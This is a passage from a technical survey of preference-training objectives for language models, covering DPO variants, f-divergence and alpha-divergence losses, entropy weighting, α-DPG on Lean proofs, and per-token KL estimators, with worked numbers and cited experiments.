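*C2-DPO* (2025) observes that the loss supplies one equation for two unknown probabilities. Here, any policy of the form (8s, s, 1 − 9s) minimizes the loss. This is consistent with GPO's equivalence theorem, which guarantees only that a policy minimizing the loss is also the best KL-penalized policy for some reward function that fits the data. A reward function fitted to A and B can give C any reward, and the policy in the last row is the best one for a reward function that puts C 3.9 above A.

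Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give a more extreme case, in which the reference never produces C but the policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) still minimizes the DPO loss. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that gradient training cannot reach this policy, because a response whose probability starts at exactly zero stays at zero. It attributes the problem to the missing KL term rather than the loss. The argument holds for exact zeros, but a language model's softmax does not produce them. In a small test by Xu and colleagues, with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23.

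Whether the drift happens depends on how the model is parameterized. If every response had its own logit, a DPO step would raise A's logit, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. Training in the example would then end near (0.83, 0.10, 0.07). A language model uses the same parameters for all responses, so lowering the probability of a rejected response also lowers the probability of similar ones, often including the chosen one.

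*Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses fell steadily under DPO. In a test on a model that handles images and text, *ACPO* (2026) found final implicit rewards of about +2 for the chosen response and −25 for the rejected one, so over 90% of the margin came from making the rejected response less likely. The chosen response's reward had risen early and then fallen.

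A decline in the likelihood of the chosen responses is not always harmful. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that win rates first improved as this likelihood fell, and worsened only after a certain point.

Guo and colleagues propose a remedy based on their exact split. The penalty needs no labels, so the trainer can also apply it to unlabeled responses. Their method, PRO, combines all the unlabeled responses into one "hyper response", whose probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labeled ones. In the example, the hyper response is C. The penalties for the pairs A–C and B–C add up to 0.30 for the intended result and 3.61 for the drift to C.

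In real text, the labeled responses have almost none of the probability, so the hyper response's density ratio is practically 1. The added terms then restrain log u_w and log u_l separately. This discourages both from collapsing together, but it does not control how probability moves among the unlabeled responses.

When Guo and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B on HH, DPO's responses became much longer and its win rate fell, while PRO's response length and win rate stayed level. On Mistral-7B, with the best β for each method, the pairwise version of PRO had a length-adjusted win rate of 20.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 18.4% for DPO.

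Two other proposals change the objective itself. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) adds an explicit KL penalty to a pairwise loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the generator in f-DPO, and its SquaredPO loss reduced the decline while remaining competitive with DPO.

### Pairs that training has already separated

Most preference datasets contain each pair only once, so the labels for each pair are unanimous. With p = 1, the preference term in the exact split is −m/2, and the penalty approaches m/2 − log 2 as the margin m grows. The m/2 terms cancel, so the DPO loss flattens out and has no minimum at any finite margin. Training keeps widening the margin, but the slope of the loss shrinks in magnitude from 0.5 at the start to 0.047 at m = 3.

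The exponential and Savage losses behave in the same way. The hinge and truncated squared losses stop increasing the margin once m reaches 1, and the squared loss pulls larger margins back toward 1. *A Principled Loss Function for Direct Language Model Alignment* (2025) proposes a compromise, a loss of the form −m e^(−m). Its minimum is also at m = 1, but its gradient at m = 3 is only 0.10, compared with 4 for the squared loss.

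Tang and colleagues show the consequences with three responses that are equally likely under the reference. The first beats the other two, the second beats the third, and β = 1. Under the logistic, exponential and Savage losses, the policy converges to always giving the first response. The squared loss has a target of 1 for each margin, but all three margins can't equal 1 because the margin between the first and third responses is the sum of the other two. The policy that minimizes this loss gives the three responses probabilities of 56%, 29% and 15%.

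Real preferences are rarely unanimous, and a language model generalizes across similar pairs whose labels sometimes conflict, which limits the margins. Tang and colleagues found that the logistic, exponential and Savage losses were reasonably well behaved in practice.

Hu and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies to every loss in GPO and f-DPO. The margin measures change from the reference, so it starts at zero even for pairs where the reference is already right. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, a policy that improves where the reference is poor must get worse where the reference is ideal.

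Suppose 90% of people prefer A to B, and the reference model already gives A a probability of 90% and B 10%. DPO with β = 1 multiplies the odds of A by 9, which raises its probability to 98.8%. This is harmful only if the goal is to match how often people prefer each response. KL-penalized reinforcement learning with the Bradley–Terry reward would produce the same result.

### β and loss shape in language models

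To compare the losses, Tang and colleagues trained T5 models to summarize text. (They give the model size as 700 million parameters in one place and 110 million in another.) An 11-billion-parameter preference model labeled the training pairs and judged the results. The researchers varied β and evaluated each model every 2,000 steps, up to 20,000.

Under all six losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. The peaks were similar in height and came at similar KL divergences. The best β was about 1 for the squared and truncated squared losses, and mostly about 10 for the others. At large β, the squared and truncated squared losses kept the KL divergence lowest, followed by the hinge loss. At small β, the losses differed little.

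The curvature at m = 0 does not explain this pattern. The exponential loss has the same ratio as the squared loss but behaved like the logistic loss, whose tail it shares. The truncated squared loss behaved like the squared loss even though it does not decrease m once m exceeds 1, so a loss seems to produce this behavior as long as it stops increasing m.

Tang and colleagues also tracked the squared penalty and the KL divergence during training with the squared loss. The two rose together at large β, the penalty from about 0.03 to 3 and the KL divergence from about 0.3 to 30. The relationship weakened at small β, when the policy moved far from the reference.

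The KL divergence and the penalty both grew by a factor of 100, with the KL divergence about ten times as large, although the GPO paper describes the KL divergence as varying much more drastically. If the data came from the policy itself, the KL divergence would be about half the penalty for small departures from the reference policy. The gap suggests that the probabilities of the policy's own responses changed much more than those of the responses in the dataset.

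In a second experiment, PaLM 2 compared the trained models' summaries with those of the supervised model on 2,000 examples. The choice of β affected the win rate more than the shape of the loss did. All the losses did best with β between 0.1 and 1, and their peak win rates were similar.

Rafailov and colleagues found a clearer difference in an independent test, which trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β. All three methods over-optimized, and with a weak constraint most runs peaked within the first quarter of the data. IPO reached lower KL divergences at the same β and over-optimized less, with little or no over-optimization in the largest model. Part of this advantage may come from the strength of IPO's penalty rather than the shape of its loss, because at equal β the squared loss starts with twice DPO's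 relative penalty.

Two statistical studies tested the same six losses outside language modeling. *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (2025) and *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (2026) both found that the other five performed about as well as the logistic loss. Both studies' objectives also include a term that fits the samples directly, so the estimates did not have to rely on the implied penalty.

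### f-Trajectory Balance

The link between a squared loss and KL extends to other f-divergences. Fawkes and Hartford (2026), in *f-Trajectory Balance*, start from an explicit target distribution p and the difference

Δ = log π(y) − log p(y).

A loss that depends only on Δ is translation-invariant, because adding the same number to both log-probabilities leaves it unchanged. For a divergence with generator f, they define

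L(Δ) = ∫ (f'(e^t) − f'(1)) dt, from t = 0 to t = Δ.

The slope of this loss is f'(π/p) − f'(1). For responses sampled from the policy and then held fixed, the average gradient of the loss is therefore the f-DPG gradient of D_f(π, p), with f'(1) as the baseline. The table gives the loss when the policy makes a response about 20 times too rare (Δ = −3) or too common (Δ = 3).

| Divergence from p | L(Δ) | Δ = −3 | Δ = 3 |
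|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | Δ²/2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Alpha, α = 1/2 | 4e^(−Δ/2) + 2Δ − 4 | 7.9 | 2.9 |
| Forward KL | e^(−Δ) + Δ − 1 | 16.1 | 2.0 |
| Chi-squared (halved) | e^Δ − Δ − 1 | 2.0 | 16.1 |

Conversely, any strictly convex loss L with its minimum at Δ = 0 has a matching generator f, with f'(u) = L'(log u) up to scale and a constant. *Beyond Squared Error* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had earlier proved a similar correspondence for GFlowNets, models that build objects step by step and are trained to sample them in proportion to their reward.

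DPO's own penalty makes a surprising example. Applied to single responses at β = 1, with the reference as the target, log cosh(Δ/2) has f'(u) = (u − 1)/(2(u + 1)). The matching divergence is the KL divergence from π_ref to the average of π and π_ref, which is one of the two terms in JS, not reverse KL. (DPO applies the penalty to differences within pairs, so the match is not exact.)

With a fixed dataset, the average over π becomes an average over μ, and the result is generally not the gradient of D_f(π, p). The baseline f'(1) now also affects the average gradient. All the losses in the table still have p as their minimizer if the model can represent p and the data cover every response that p allows. If the model cannot represent p, the minimizer depends on how often each response appears in the data.

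This guarantee assumes that the trainer knows the normalizing constant Z. Fawkes and Hartford usually have to estimate it from a batch of responses, and then the loss depends only on differences in Δ. A policy that gives every response in the data half its probability under p, and puts the other half of its probability elsewhere, therefore also has zero loss. With two responses and the squared loss, the method reduces to fitting ρ to (r_w − r_l)/β. IPO does the same with the reward gap fixed at 1, so the missing-response problem returns. Fresh samples fix this because a response enters the data once the policy starts to produce it often.

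Fawkes and Hartford tested the losses on a grid with a reward peak in each of its four corners. Forward KL and the alpha-divergence with α = 1/2 found all four peaks faster than reverse KL did, while chi-squared stayed at the first peak it found. In molecule design, a loss slightly on the forward KL side of reverse KL produced more diverse molecules, and a loss slightly on the other side collapsed. Moving from the first loss to the second during training gave more diverse high-reward molecules.

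They also trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on mathematics problems. They sampled the responses from a copy of the policy that was 50 steps old. Again, the losses that gave higher entropy gave lower reward, and forward KL was among the higher-entropy losses.

These runs used L(βΔ)/β instead of L(Δ) to keep the exponentials manageable. By the same correspondence, the loss labeled forward KL then matches an alpha-divergence with α = β, which is forward KL only when β = 1. The training data was also repeatedly replaced, so the results do not show how these losses would behave on a fixed preference dataset.

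## Tunable divergences: alpha-divergence and skewed KL

The alpha-divergence lets a trainer choose a point between reverse and forward KL. For a policy π and a second distribution q, it is

D_α(π, q) = (1 − Σ π(y)^(1−α) q(y)^α) / (α(1 − α)), with α between 0 and 1.

Here q is the reference policy when the divergence is used as a penalty, and the target p when it is used as a distance. The alpha-divergence approaches reverse KL as α nears 0 and forward KL as α nears 1, and at α = 0.5 it is a multiple of the squared Hellinger distance. In the f-DPO dialogue experiment, values of α from 0.3 to 0.7 gave entropies between those of the two KLs.

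The direction in which α runs varies between papers. *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, whose method is α-DPG, uses the opposite direction from this report. *APO*, by Wang (2025, not the Wang of f-DPO), uses the same direction as this report and changes α during training. Two other papers use α for the weight on an entropy term, which does not give an alpha-divergence: *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (Omura, Fujita and Kataoka, 2025), which introduces H-DPO, and *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), which introduces Soft Preference Learning (SPL).

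| Method | Its parameter | Value at reverse KL | Value at forward KL | Written here as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-DPO | α | 0 | 1 | α |
| APO | α | 0 | 1 | α |
| α-DPG | α | 1 | 0 | 1 − α |
| H-DPO | α | 1 | none | τ |
| SPL | α/β | 1 | none | τ |

### From an exponential to a power law

When the alpha-divergence is the penalty toward the reference, the best policy follows the power law u = (1 − α(r − λ)/β)^(−1/α). With c = λ + β/α, this becomes

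u = (β/(α(c − r)))^(1/α).

The constant c always lies above the highest reward, and a response's density ratio u depends on how far its reward falls below c. Doubling this shortfall divides u by 2 under forward KL, by 4 at α = 1/2, and by 1,024 at α = 0.1. Reverse KL has no such bound, and each drop of β in reward divides u by e. The power law approaches this exponential as α shrinks to 0, because (1 − αz)^(−1/α) approaches e^z.

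The table shows how much probability the worse of two responses keeps if the reference gives them equal probability and β = 0.1.

| α | Reward gap of 1 | Reward gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reverse KL) | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 485 million |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 94,000 |
| 0.25 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 2,300 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 65 | 1 in 230 |
| 1 (forward KL) | 1 in 21 | 1 in 41 |

Even α = 0.1 is far from reverse KL for responses with low rewards.

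### α-DPG: training toward verified proofs

α-DPG instead uses the alpha-divergence as a distance to a fixed target p, the reference policy restricted to its correct answers. Each training step has four parts:

1. Sample four answers to each problem from the policy and check them.
2. Estimate Z, the reference policy's chance of answering correctly, by averaging π_ref/π over the four answers and counting wrong ones as zero.
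3. Give each answer the pseudo-reward (p/π)^α − 1, capped at 10, where p is π_ref/Z for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. Subtract the average pseudo-reward of the other three answers and take a policy gradient step.

The pseudo-reward is the f-DPG pseudo-reward multiplied by α. In the table, a correct answer is "too rare" if the policy gives it a quarter of its target probability, and "too common" if the policy gives it four times its target probability.

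| α | Correct, too rare | Correct, too common | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (forward KL) | 3 | −0.75 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | −0.13 | −1 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.001 | −1 |

At α = 0.001, all correct answers receive nearly the same pseudo-reward, so α-DPG behaves like ordinary reinforcement learning on correctness with no penalty. A larger α gives more pseudo-reward to correct answers that have become too rare.

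Since Z comes from the same four answers, the estimate of p/π cannot exceed 4, whatever the true ratio is, so the cap of 10 should never apply. Yet the researchers report that training with α of about 0.5 or more is unstable without the cap. Estimating Z from 128 of the reference model's answers had no clear benefit.

The researchers also split the divergence into two parts. Let s be the share of the policy's answers that are correct, and π⁺ the policy restricted to those answers. Then

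D_α(π, p) = (1 − s^(1−α))/(α(1 − α)) + s^(1−α) D_α(π⁺, p).

The first term penalizes wrong answers, and the second measures how far the correct ones are from their target proportions. As α goes to 0, the first term grows without limit while the second stays finite. In one of the paper's examples, the target assigns 50% probability to each of two correct answers. Policy A gives them 33% each and a wrong answer 34%. Policy B gives them 80% and 10%, and the wrong answer 10%. Policy A is closer to the target at α = 0.9, but policy B is closer at α = 0.5.

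### Precision and coverage in Lean

The experiments used Lean, a proof assistant that checks formal proofs. The reference model was the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT. The researchers took 10,000 solvable problems from the Lean Workbook dataset, kept 200 for testing and trained for 200 steps. They sampled 256 proofs per test problem. Pass@1 measures precision, the chance that a single proof is correct, and pass@256 measures coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct proof. The last column is the entropy of the premises, the earlier results that the proofs cite.

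| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Premise entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| α-DPG, α = 1 | 61.8% | 88.0% | 3.90 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.75 | 62.1% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.5 | 62.8% | 86.5% | 3.86 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.1 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.04 | 69.7% | 86.0% | 3.16 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.001 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
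| GRPO, reverse KL with β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% | 3.23 |
| Training on pass@k | 55.9% | 87.5% | 4.27 |

Lowering α raises precision by 10 points and lowers coverage by about 7. Most of this change happens when α is very small. Lowering α from 1 to 0.1 raises precision by 5 points and lowers coverage by only 2.

With 200 test problems, each problem counts for half a percentage point of coverage. The best coverage, at α = 0.75, is 177 problems, only two more than with training on pass@k and four more than the reference model. The drop to 163 at α = 0.001 is harder to explain by chance. Luck probably contributed to the apparently excellent compromise at α = 0.04, since coverage was 84.5% at α = 0.05 and 81.5% at α = 0.03.

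GRPO with a reverse KL penalty comes close to α-DPG with forward KL, and GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs comes close to α-DPG with α = 0.1. The experiment included only one strong KL penalty, and varying β might have produced a similar curve to varying α. The results therefore show that α controls the trade-off, but not that varying α gives a better trade-off than varying β.

Training with GRPO or α = 0.001 made many problems of medium difficulty easy, but the trained models failed in all 256 attempts on some hard problems that the reference model had occasionally solved. With α = 0.75, this happened on only three problems. In a separate check of one problem, the GRPO-trained model wrote the same proof 16 times.

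The fall in premise entropy is less informative because it appears to cover all 256 proofs, including the wrong ones. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) finds that wrong answers usually have several times the entropy of correct ones, so total entropy can fall just because accuracy rises. It proposes applying the KL penalty only to the distribution of correct answers. In its experiments, this penalty preserved the entropy of correct answers and held back accuracy less than an ordinary KL penalty did.

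Since every α has the same best policy, the trade-off must come from the model's limited capacity, the path that training takes or the approximations in the gradient. The α-DPG paper suggests testing the effect of the path by starting near forward KL and moving toward reverse KL during training. If the final model keeps more diversity than one trained near reverse KL from the start, the path contributes to the trade-off.

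### APO: changing alpha during training

APO follows a schedule of this kind. For each prompt, it samples eight answers and compares two sets of shares within the group. The target shares are a softmax of the answers' advantages. The policy's shares are a softmax of (log π − log π_old)/0.8, where π_old is the policy that produced the samples. The loss is the alpha-divergence between the two, with

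α = 0.9 − 0.55 × confidence × improvement.

Confidence is 0 when the policy gives every answer an equal share and 1 when it gives everything to one answer. Improvement is 0 unless the average reward exceeds its recent level, and approaches 1 for large gains. The rule multiplies confidence by improvement, so the divergence stays near forward KL when a policy grows confident without improving. A second version picks α so that about half of the answers effectively contribute to each update.

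Wang trained Qwen3-1.7B on Level 3 problems from the MATH dataset, rewarding correct answers. He compared the two schedules with a fixed α of 0.6, a forward KL loss and GSPO (a variant of GRPO). All five methods ended with an average training reward of about 0.6 to 0.7. Wang reports neither diversity nor accuracy on new problems.

The equations suggest why the results were so similar. In the published algorithm, the trainer updates the policy once per batch, so π still equals π_old when it calculates the loss. The policy's shares are then equal, confidence is 0, and the first schedule never moves α from 0.9. Changing α would also have little effect at that point. If answers are only right or wrong, α changes only the size of each prompt's gradient, not its direction. Compared with α near 0, α = 0.9 gives 71% more weight to a prompt with one correct answer out of eight and 23% less to a prompt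 with four. APO therefore does not provide the test proposed in the α-DPG paper.

### Skewed KL

Skewed KL also softens the KL divergence with an adjustable parameter. It compares one distribution with a mixture of both:

- skewed reverse KL is KL(π‖(1 − s)π_ref + sπ);
- skewed forward KL is KL(π_ref‖(1 − s)π + sπ_ref).

Setting s = 0 gives the ordinary KLs. For s above 0, the mixture gives each text at least s times the probability that the distribution on the left gives it, so neither divergence can exceed log(1/s). At s = 0.1 the limit is 2.3 nats, even if the policy produces texts that have zero probability under the reference. A skewed reverse KL could therefore measure the distance to a target like α-DPG's, for which ordinary reverse KL is infinite.

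At s = 1/2, both mixtures are the average of the two distributions. The conventional JS divergence is the average of these two skewed KLs, and f-DPO's generator gives their sum.

A finite limit also weakens the defense against improbable responses. When a policy raises a response's probability from one in a million to 50%, skewed reverse KL with s = 0.1 is 0.83, compared with 6.2 for reverse KL. If the response starts at one in a trillion, skewed reverse KL is still 0.83, while reverse KL rises to 13.1.

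Skewed reverse KL has the generator u log(u/(1 − s + su)), whose slope falls to −∞ as u approaches 0, so it has an f-DPO loss. Skewed forward KL has the generator −log((1 − s)u + s), whose slope at u = 0 is finite and equal to −(1 − s)/s, or −9 at s = 0.1. The best policy can then assign some responses zero probability, and the f-DPO theorem does not apply. For both divergences, f''(1) is (1 − s)², so skewing with s = 0.1 weakens the penalty on small departures from the reference policy by 19%.

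Researchers have used skewed KL mainly for distillation, in which a small language model learns to imitate a larger one. It also appears implicitly in preference training, because the log cosh penalty in the DPO loss roughly corresponds to skewed forward KL with s = 1/2.

### Weighting entropy separately

H-DPO and SPL adjust diversity without using another f-divergence. They split reverse KL into two parts:

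KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π).

The cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) is the average of −log π_ref over the policy's responses, so it penalizes responses that are unlikely under the reference. The entropy H(π) favors variety. Both methods give the entropy its own weight τ:

maximize E[r] − β H(π, π_ref) + τβ H(π).

The best policy is proportional to π_ref^(1/τ) exp(r/(τβ)). This is DPO's best policy raised to the power 1/τ, so τ acts as a temperature on whole responses. The loss changes in only one place:

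−log σ(τβ log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)) − β log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l))).

Unless τ = 1, the penalty is not an f-divergence, because it depends on more than the density ratio and because the reference policy does not minimize it. Training would therefore move the policy to a flatter or sharper version of the reference even if all rewards were equal.

Omura and colleagues mostly use τ below 1 to make the policy sharper. They fitted a single bell curve to two overlapping ones using reverse KL, which is usually considered mode-seeking, and found that the fitted curve spread across both peaks when they were close together. With τ = 0.6, it concentrated on one peak. They then trained a Mistral-7B model on the UltraFeedback preference dataset with β = 0.01, using three random seeds. The table gives diversity at a sampling temperature of 1, and accuracy at a temperature of 0 or 0.1 on mathematics (GSM8K), programming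 (HumanEval) and instruction following (IFEval).

| τ | Entropy | Self-BLEU | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.718 | 0.252 | – | – | – |
| 1.1 | 1.483 | 0.293 | – | – | – |
| 1 (DPO) | 1.323 | 0.326 | 26.4% | 28.8% | 59.6% |
| 0.95 | 1.223 | 0.339 | 27.8% | 30.7% | 60.2% |
| 0.9 | 1.113 | 0.364 | 28.8% | 29.6% | 60.9% |
| 0.8 | 0.977 | 0.391 | 28.7% | 27.8% | 59.9% |

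The weight controls diversity reliably, but the gains in accuracy are small. Omura and colleagues also tried lowering DPO's β from 0.01 to 0.009, which gives the policy's log-probabilities the same coefficient as τ = 0.9 does. This did not reproduce the gains, and it lowered HumanEval by 2.4 points, more than H-DPO's best gain on that test. Such a small change in β should hardly matter, so the variation between training runs may be larger than the reported errors suggest. With Llama-3.2-1B, H-DPO improved IFEval by about a point at τ = 0.9 but lowered HumanEval from 2.7% to 0.6%.

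Slocum and colleagues set τ above 1 to keep minority preferences from disappearing. Suppose 80% of people prefer one of two responses that are equally likely under the reference. At β = 0.1, DPO's best policy raises the 4-to-1 odds to the tenth power, about a million to one. Setting τ = 2 lowers the odds to 1,024 to 1, and it takes τ = 10 to bring them back to 4 to 1. DPO with β = 1 would also give 4 to 1, but would keep the policy closer to the reference. Slocum and colleagues kept β at 0.1 throughout, so their experiments do not show whether a separate entropy weight works better than a larger β.

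Ordinary sampling temperature acts on each token separately, and a few bad tokens can ruin a long text. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (*Improving Diversity in Language Models*, 2025) show that raising the temperature beyond some point usually reduces coverage of the desired texts, because probability shifts to unacceptable tokens. They recommend training for coverage and lowering the temperature afterward if necessary. Slocum and colleagues compared SPL with higher-temperature sampling by training Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH with τ from 1 to 11. They paired each of three diversity measures with each of three quality measures. SPL gave a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature in all nine pairs. It was best in six pairs when compared with DPO using filters that remove unlikely tokens.

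For mathematics, they used nearly the same base model and preference data as Omura and colleagues, but with β = 0.1. The table shows the share of problems solved within 128 attempts.

| Problems | DPO | DPO, temperature 1.1 | SPL, τ = 1.1 | SPL, τ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, medium | 85.3% | 80.2% | 81.1% | 74.4% |
| GSM8K, hard | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% | 43.1% |
| MATH, medium | 69.1% | 62.7% | 62.0% | 67.0% |
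| MATH, hard | 28.0% | 30.6% | 29.2% | 31.9% |

SPL helped only on hard problems, and only with many attempts. On a single attempt at the hard GSM8K problems, DPO solved 1.4% and SPL with τ = 1.1 solved 1.2%. The best τ differed between GSM8K and MATH, and τ = 1.2 did worse than DPO on hard GSM8K problems. SPL produced 17% more distinct solutions than DPO on GSM8K and 10% more on MATH. When both methods filtered out unlikely tokens, DPO did best on hard GSM8K problems and SPL did best on hard MATH problems.

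These results are compatible with those of Omura and colleagues, who found that τ below 1 improved pass@k on GSM8K as a whole. On HumanEval, τ = 1.1 was best once the model had more than 100 attempts. Extra entropy seems to help when correct answers are rare and the model can try many times, and to reduce accuracy otherwise.

Slocum and colleagues also measured calibration on two multiple-choice tests, TruthfulQA and MMLU, using the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D. DPO had a higher expected calibration error than the model before preference training. Raising τ reduced the error until it was lower than before preference training, with accuracy similar to DPO's. At τ slightly above 1, both accuracy and calibration were better than DPO's. They did not compare these results with DPO after rescaling its answer probabilities by an ordinary temperature. For a one-letter answer,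 a temperature on the whole response and a temperature on the token are the same operation, so rescaling might have improved calibration just as much without retraining.

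## Penalties per token and per response

Most of the divergences discussed so far compare the probabilities of whole responses, but reinforcement learning programs usually compute a penalty for each token and add up the results. The sum equals the divergence between whole responses for KL but not for JS, TV or the alpha-divergence, so for those a per-token penalty is a different objective. Even with KL, a program can compute the penalty correctly and still train the policy with the wrong gradient.

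### The chain rule for KL

Write s_t for the context of token t, meaning the prompt and the tokens before t, and u_t for the density ratio of token t in that context. A response's density ratio u is the product of its token ratios, so log u is the sum of their logarithms. Averaging over the policy's responses gives

KL(π‖π_ref) = E[Σ_t KL(π(·|s_t)‖π_ref(·|s_t))].

Forward KL follows the same rule, except that the contexts come from the reference model's responses. Summing per-token forward KLs along the policy's own responses gives a different quantity from the forward KL between full responses.

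The rule depends on the logarithm turning a product into a sum, which the generators of the other divergences do not do. Suppose each of a response's 200 tokens is an independent choice between two options, with probabilities of 50% each under the reference and 55% and 45% under the policy.

| Divergence | Sum over tokens | Whole response |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Forward KL | 1.01 | 1.01 |
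| Alpha, α = 1/2 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| JS | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| TV | 10 | 0.52 |

The sum for TV is far above the limit of 1 for whole responses.

Summing the penalty over tokens also changes how it treats improbable responses. Suppose a response has 100 tokens, each with probability 1/2 under the reference, and the policy always writes it. Computed over whole responses, TV is almost exactly 1 and JS is almost exactly 1.39. These are their upper limits, so a longer response would add almost nothing. The per-token sums are 50 for TV and 43 for JS, and they double if the response is twice as long. Reverse KL is 69 whether it is summed over tokens or computed over whole responses. A per-token TV or JS penalty thus discourages long improbable responses much more strongly than the response-level version. It still only weakly discourages a single improbable token, which adds at most 1 to TV.

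*Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* uses a third kind of sum, which adds the forward KLs at each token of the chosen and rejected responses in the dataset. The contexts therefore come from neither the policy nor the reference. Each term can be computed exactly from the two models' next-token probabilities.

### Small changes across 200 tokens

Response-level ratios become extreme even when each token's ratio is close to 1. If every token in a 200-token response is 5% more likely than under the reference, the response's ratio is 1.05^200, or about 17,300. If every token is 5% less likely, the ratio is 0.95^200, or about 0.000035. The table shows the difference in slope, f'(u) − f'(1), at these two ratios.

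| Divergence | u = 17,300 | u = 0.000035 |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 9.8 | −10.3 |
| JS | 0.7 | −9.6 |
| Forward KL | 1.0 | −28,500 |

Suppose the first response is chosen and the second rejected in an f-DPO pair, with β = 0.1. The margin m is 2.0 under reverse KL, 1.0 under JS and about 2,850 under forward KL. The gradient factor σ(−m) is 0.12 under reverse KL and 0.26 under JS. Under forward KL it is so small that a computer rounds it to zero, so the pair contributes nothing more to the gradient.

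The forward KL loss saturates after much smaller changes in token probabilities than the reverse KL loss does. If the chosen response keeps its reference probability, the margin reaches 5 under forward KL once the rejected response's tokens are 2% less likely on average, compared with 22% under reverse KL.

If the policy instead ranks the pair the wrong way around, the factor σ(−m) is 1, and the weight u f''(u) makes the push on the chosen response about 28,500 times as strong as under reverse KL. Training programs usually cap the size of the gradient, so a few pairs like this could determine the direction of an entire update.

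Forward KL's weak fit in the HH experiments may be partly due to a loss that stops for some pairs and explodes for others. This is a conjecture, and the small fall in probability that forward KL requires could explain the result on its own. One test would be to compare accuracy on short and long responses.

### Right value, wrong gradient

In reinforcement learning, an exact KL for each token requires the policy's and the reference's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which takes a lot of memory. Most programs instead estimate it from the one token that the policy sampled. They use three estimators that the researcher John Schulman described in a blog post:

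- k1 = log u_t;
- k2 = ½(log u_t)²;
- k3 = log u_t + 1/u_t − 1.

The average of k1 over the policy's samples equals the reverse KL by definition. The average of k3 also equals the reverse KL, because 1/u_t averages 1 over those samples. Unlike k1, k3 is never negative, and it usually varies less from sample to sample. The average of k2 approximates the reverse KL only when the policy is close to the reference.

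A program can put an estimate of the penalty in the loss and differentiate it, or subtract the estimate from the reward as a fixed score. Neither method is correct for every estimator, because the policy affects the average penalty both through the probabilities in the formula and through which tokens the program samples. Differentiating the estimate accounts only for the first effect, and subtracting it from the reward accounts only for the second.

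A single-token example shows the consequences. The reference gives tokens A and B a probability of 50% each, and the policy gives them 90% and 10%. The table shows how fast the penalty appears to rise, on average, as A's probability increases further. A positive slope pulls the policy back toward the reference, and a negative slope pushes it away.

| Estimator | Average value | Slope, in the loss | Slope, in the reward |
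|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reverse KL | 0.368 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| k1 | 0.368 | 0 | 2.20 |
| k2 | 0.285 | 2.20 | −1.12 |
| k3 | 0.368 | 4.44 | −2.25 |

k1 works in the reward but has no average effect in the loss. k2, which has the wrong value, gives the right gradient in the loss. k3 has the right value but the wrong gradient in both places.

The slope of 4.44 equals that of forward KL. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, prove that this holds in general (they call forward KL "reverse"). GRPO's usual penalty is k3 in the loss, so experiments reported as using a reverse KL penalty may have trained with forward KL for each token. In Tang and Munos's test with 100 possible responses, a policy trained with k3 in the loss converged to the best policy for a forward KL penalty, u = β/(λ − r), instead of the exponential solution for reverse KL.

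When k3 is used as a penalty in the reward, it gives the gradient of reverse KL minus that of forward KL. Near the reference policy, these gradients are almost equal and nearly cancel, so the penalty on the current token barely restrains the policy at first. Farther away, forward KL is often steeper, and the penalty then pushes the policy away from the reference.

Correct estimators are easy to build. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) multiplies k3 by the ratio of π(y_t|s_t) to a frozen copy of itself. This ratio equals 1, so it doesn't change k3's value, but differentiating it adds the missing part of the gradient.

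The error may not matter much in practice if the policy stays near the reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with β = 0.001, once with k3 in the loss and once with the correct gradient. The two runs reached similar rewards at a given KL from the reference. The second-order expansion predicts this, since forward and reverse KL agree for small departures.

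### The effect of a token on later penalties

The estimators above deal with one token at a time, but each token in a response becomes part of the context for all later tokens and so affects their penalties. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the full gradient for any per-token f-divergence, using π_ref/π, the inverse of the ratio used here.

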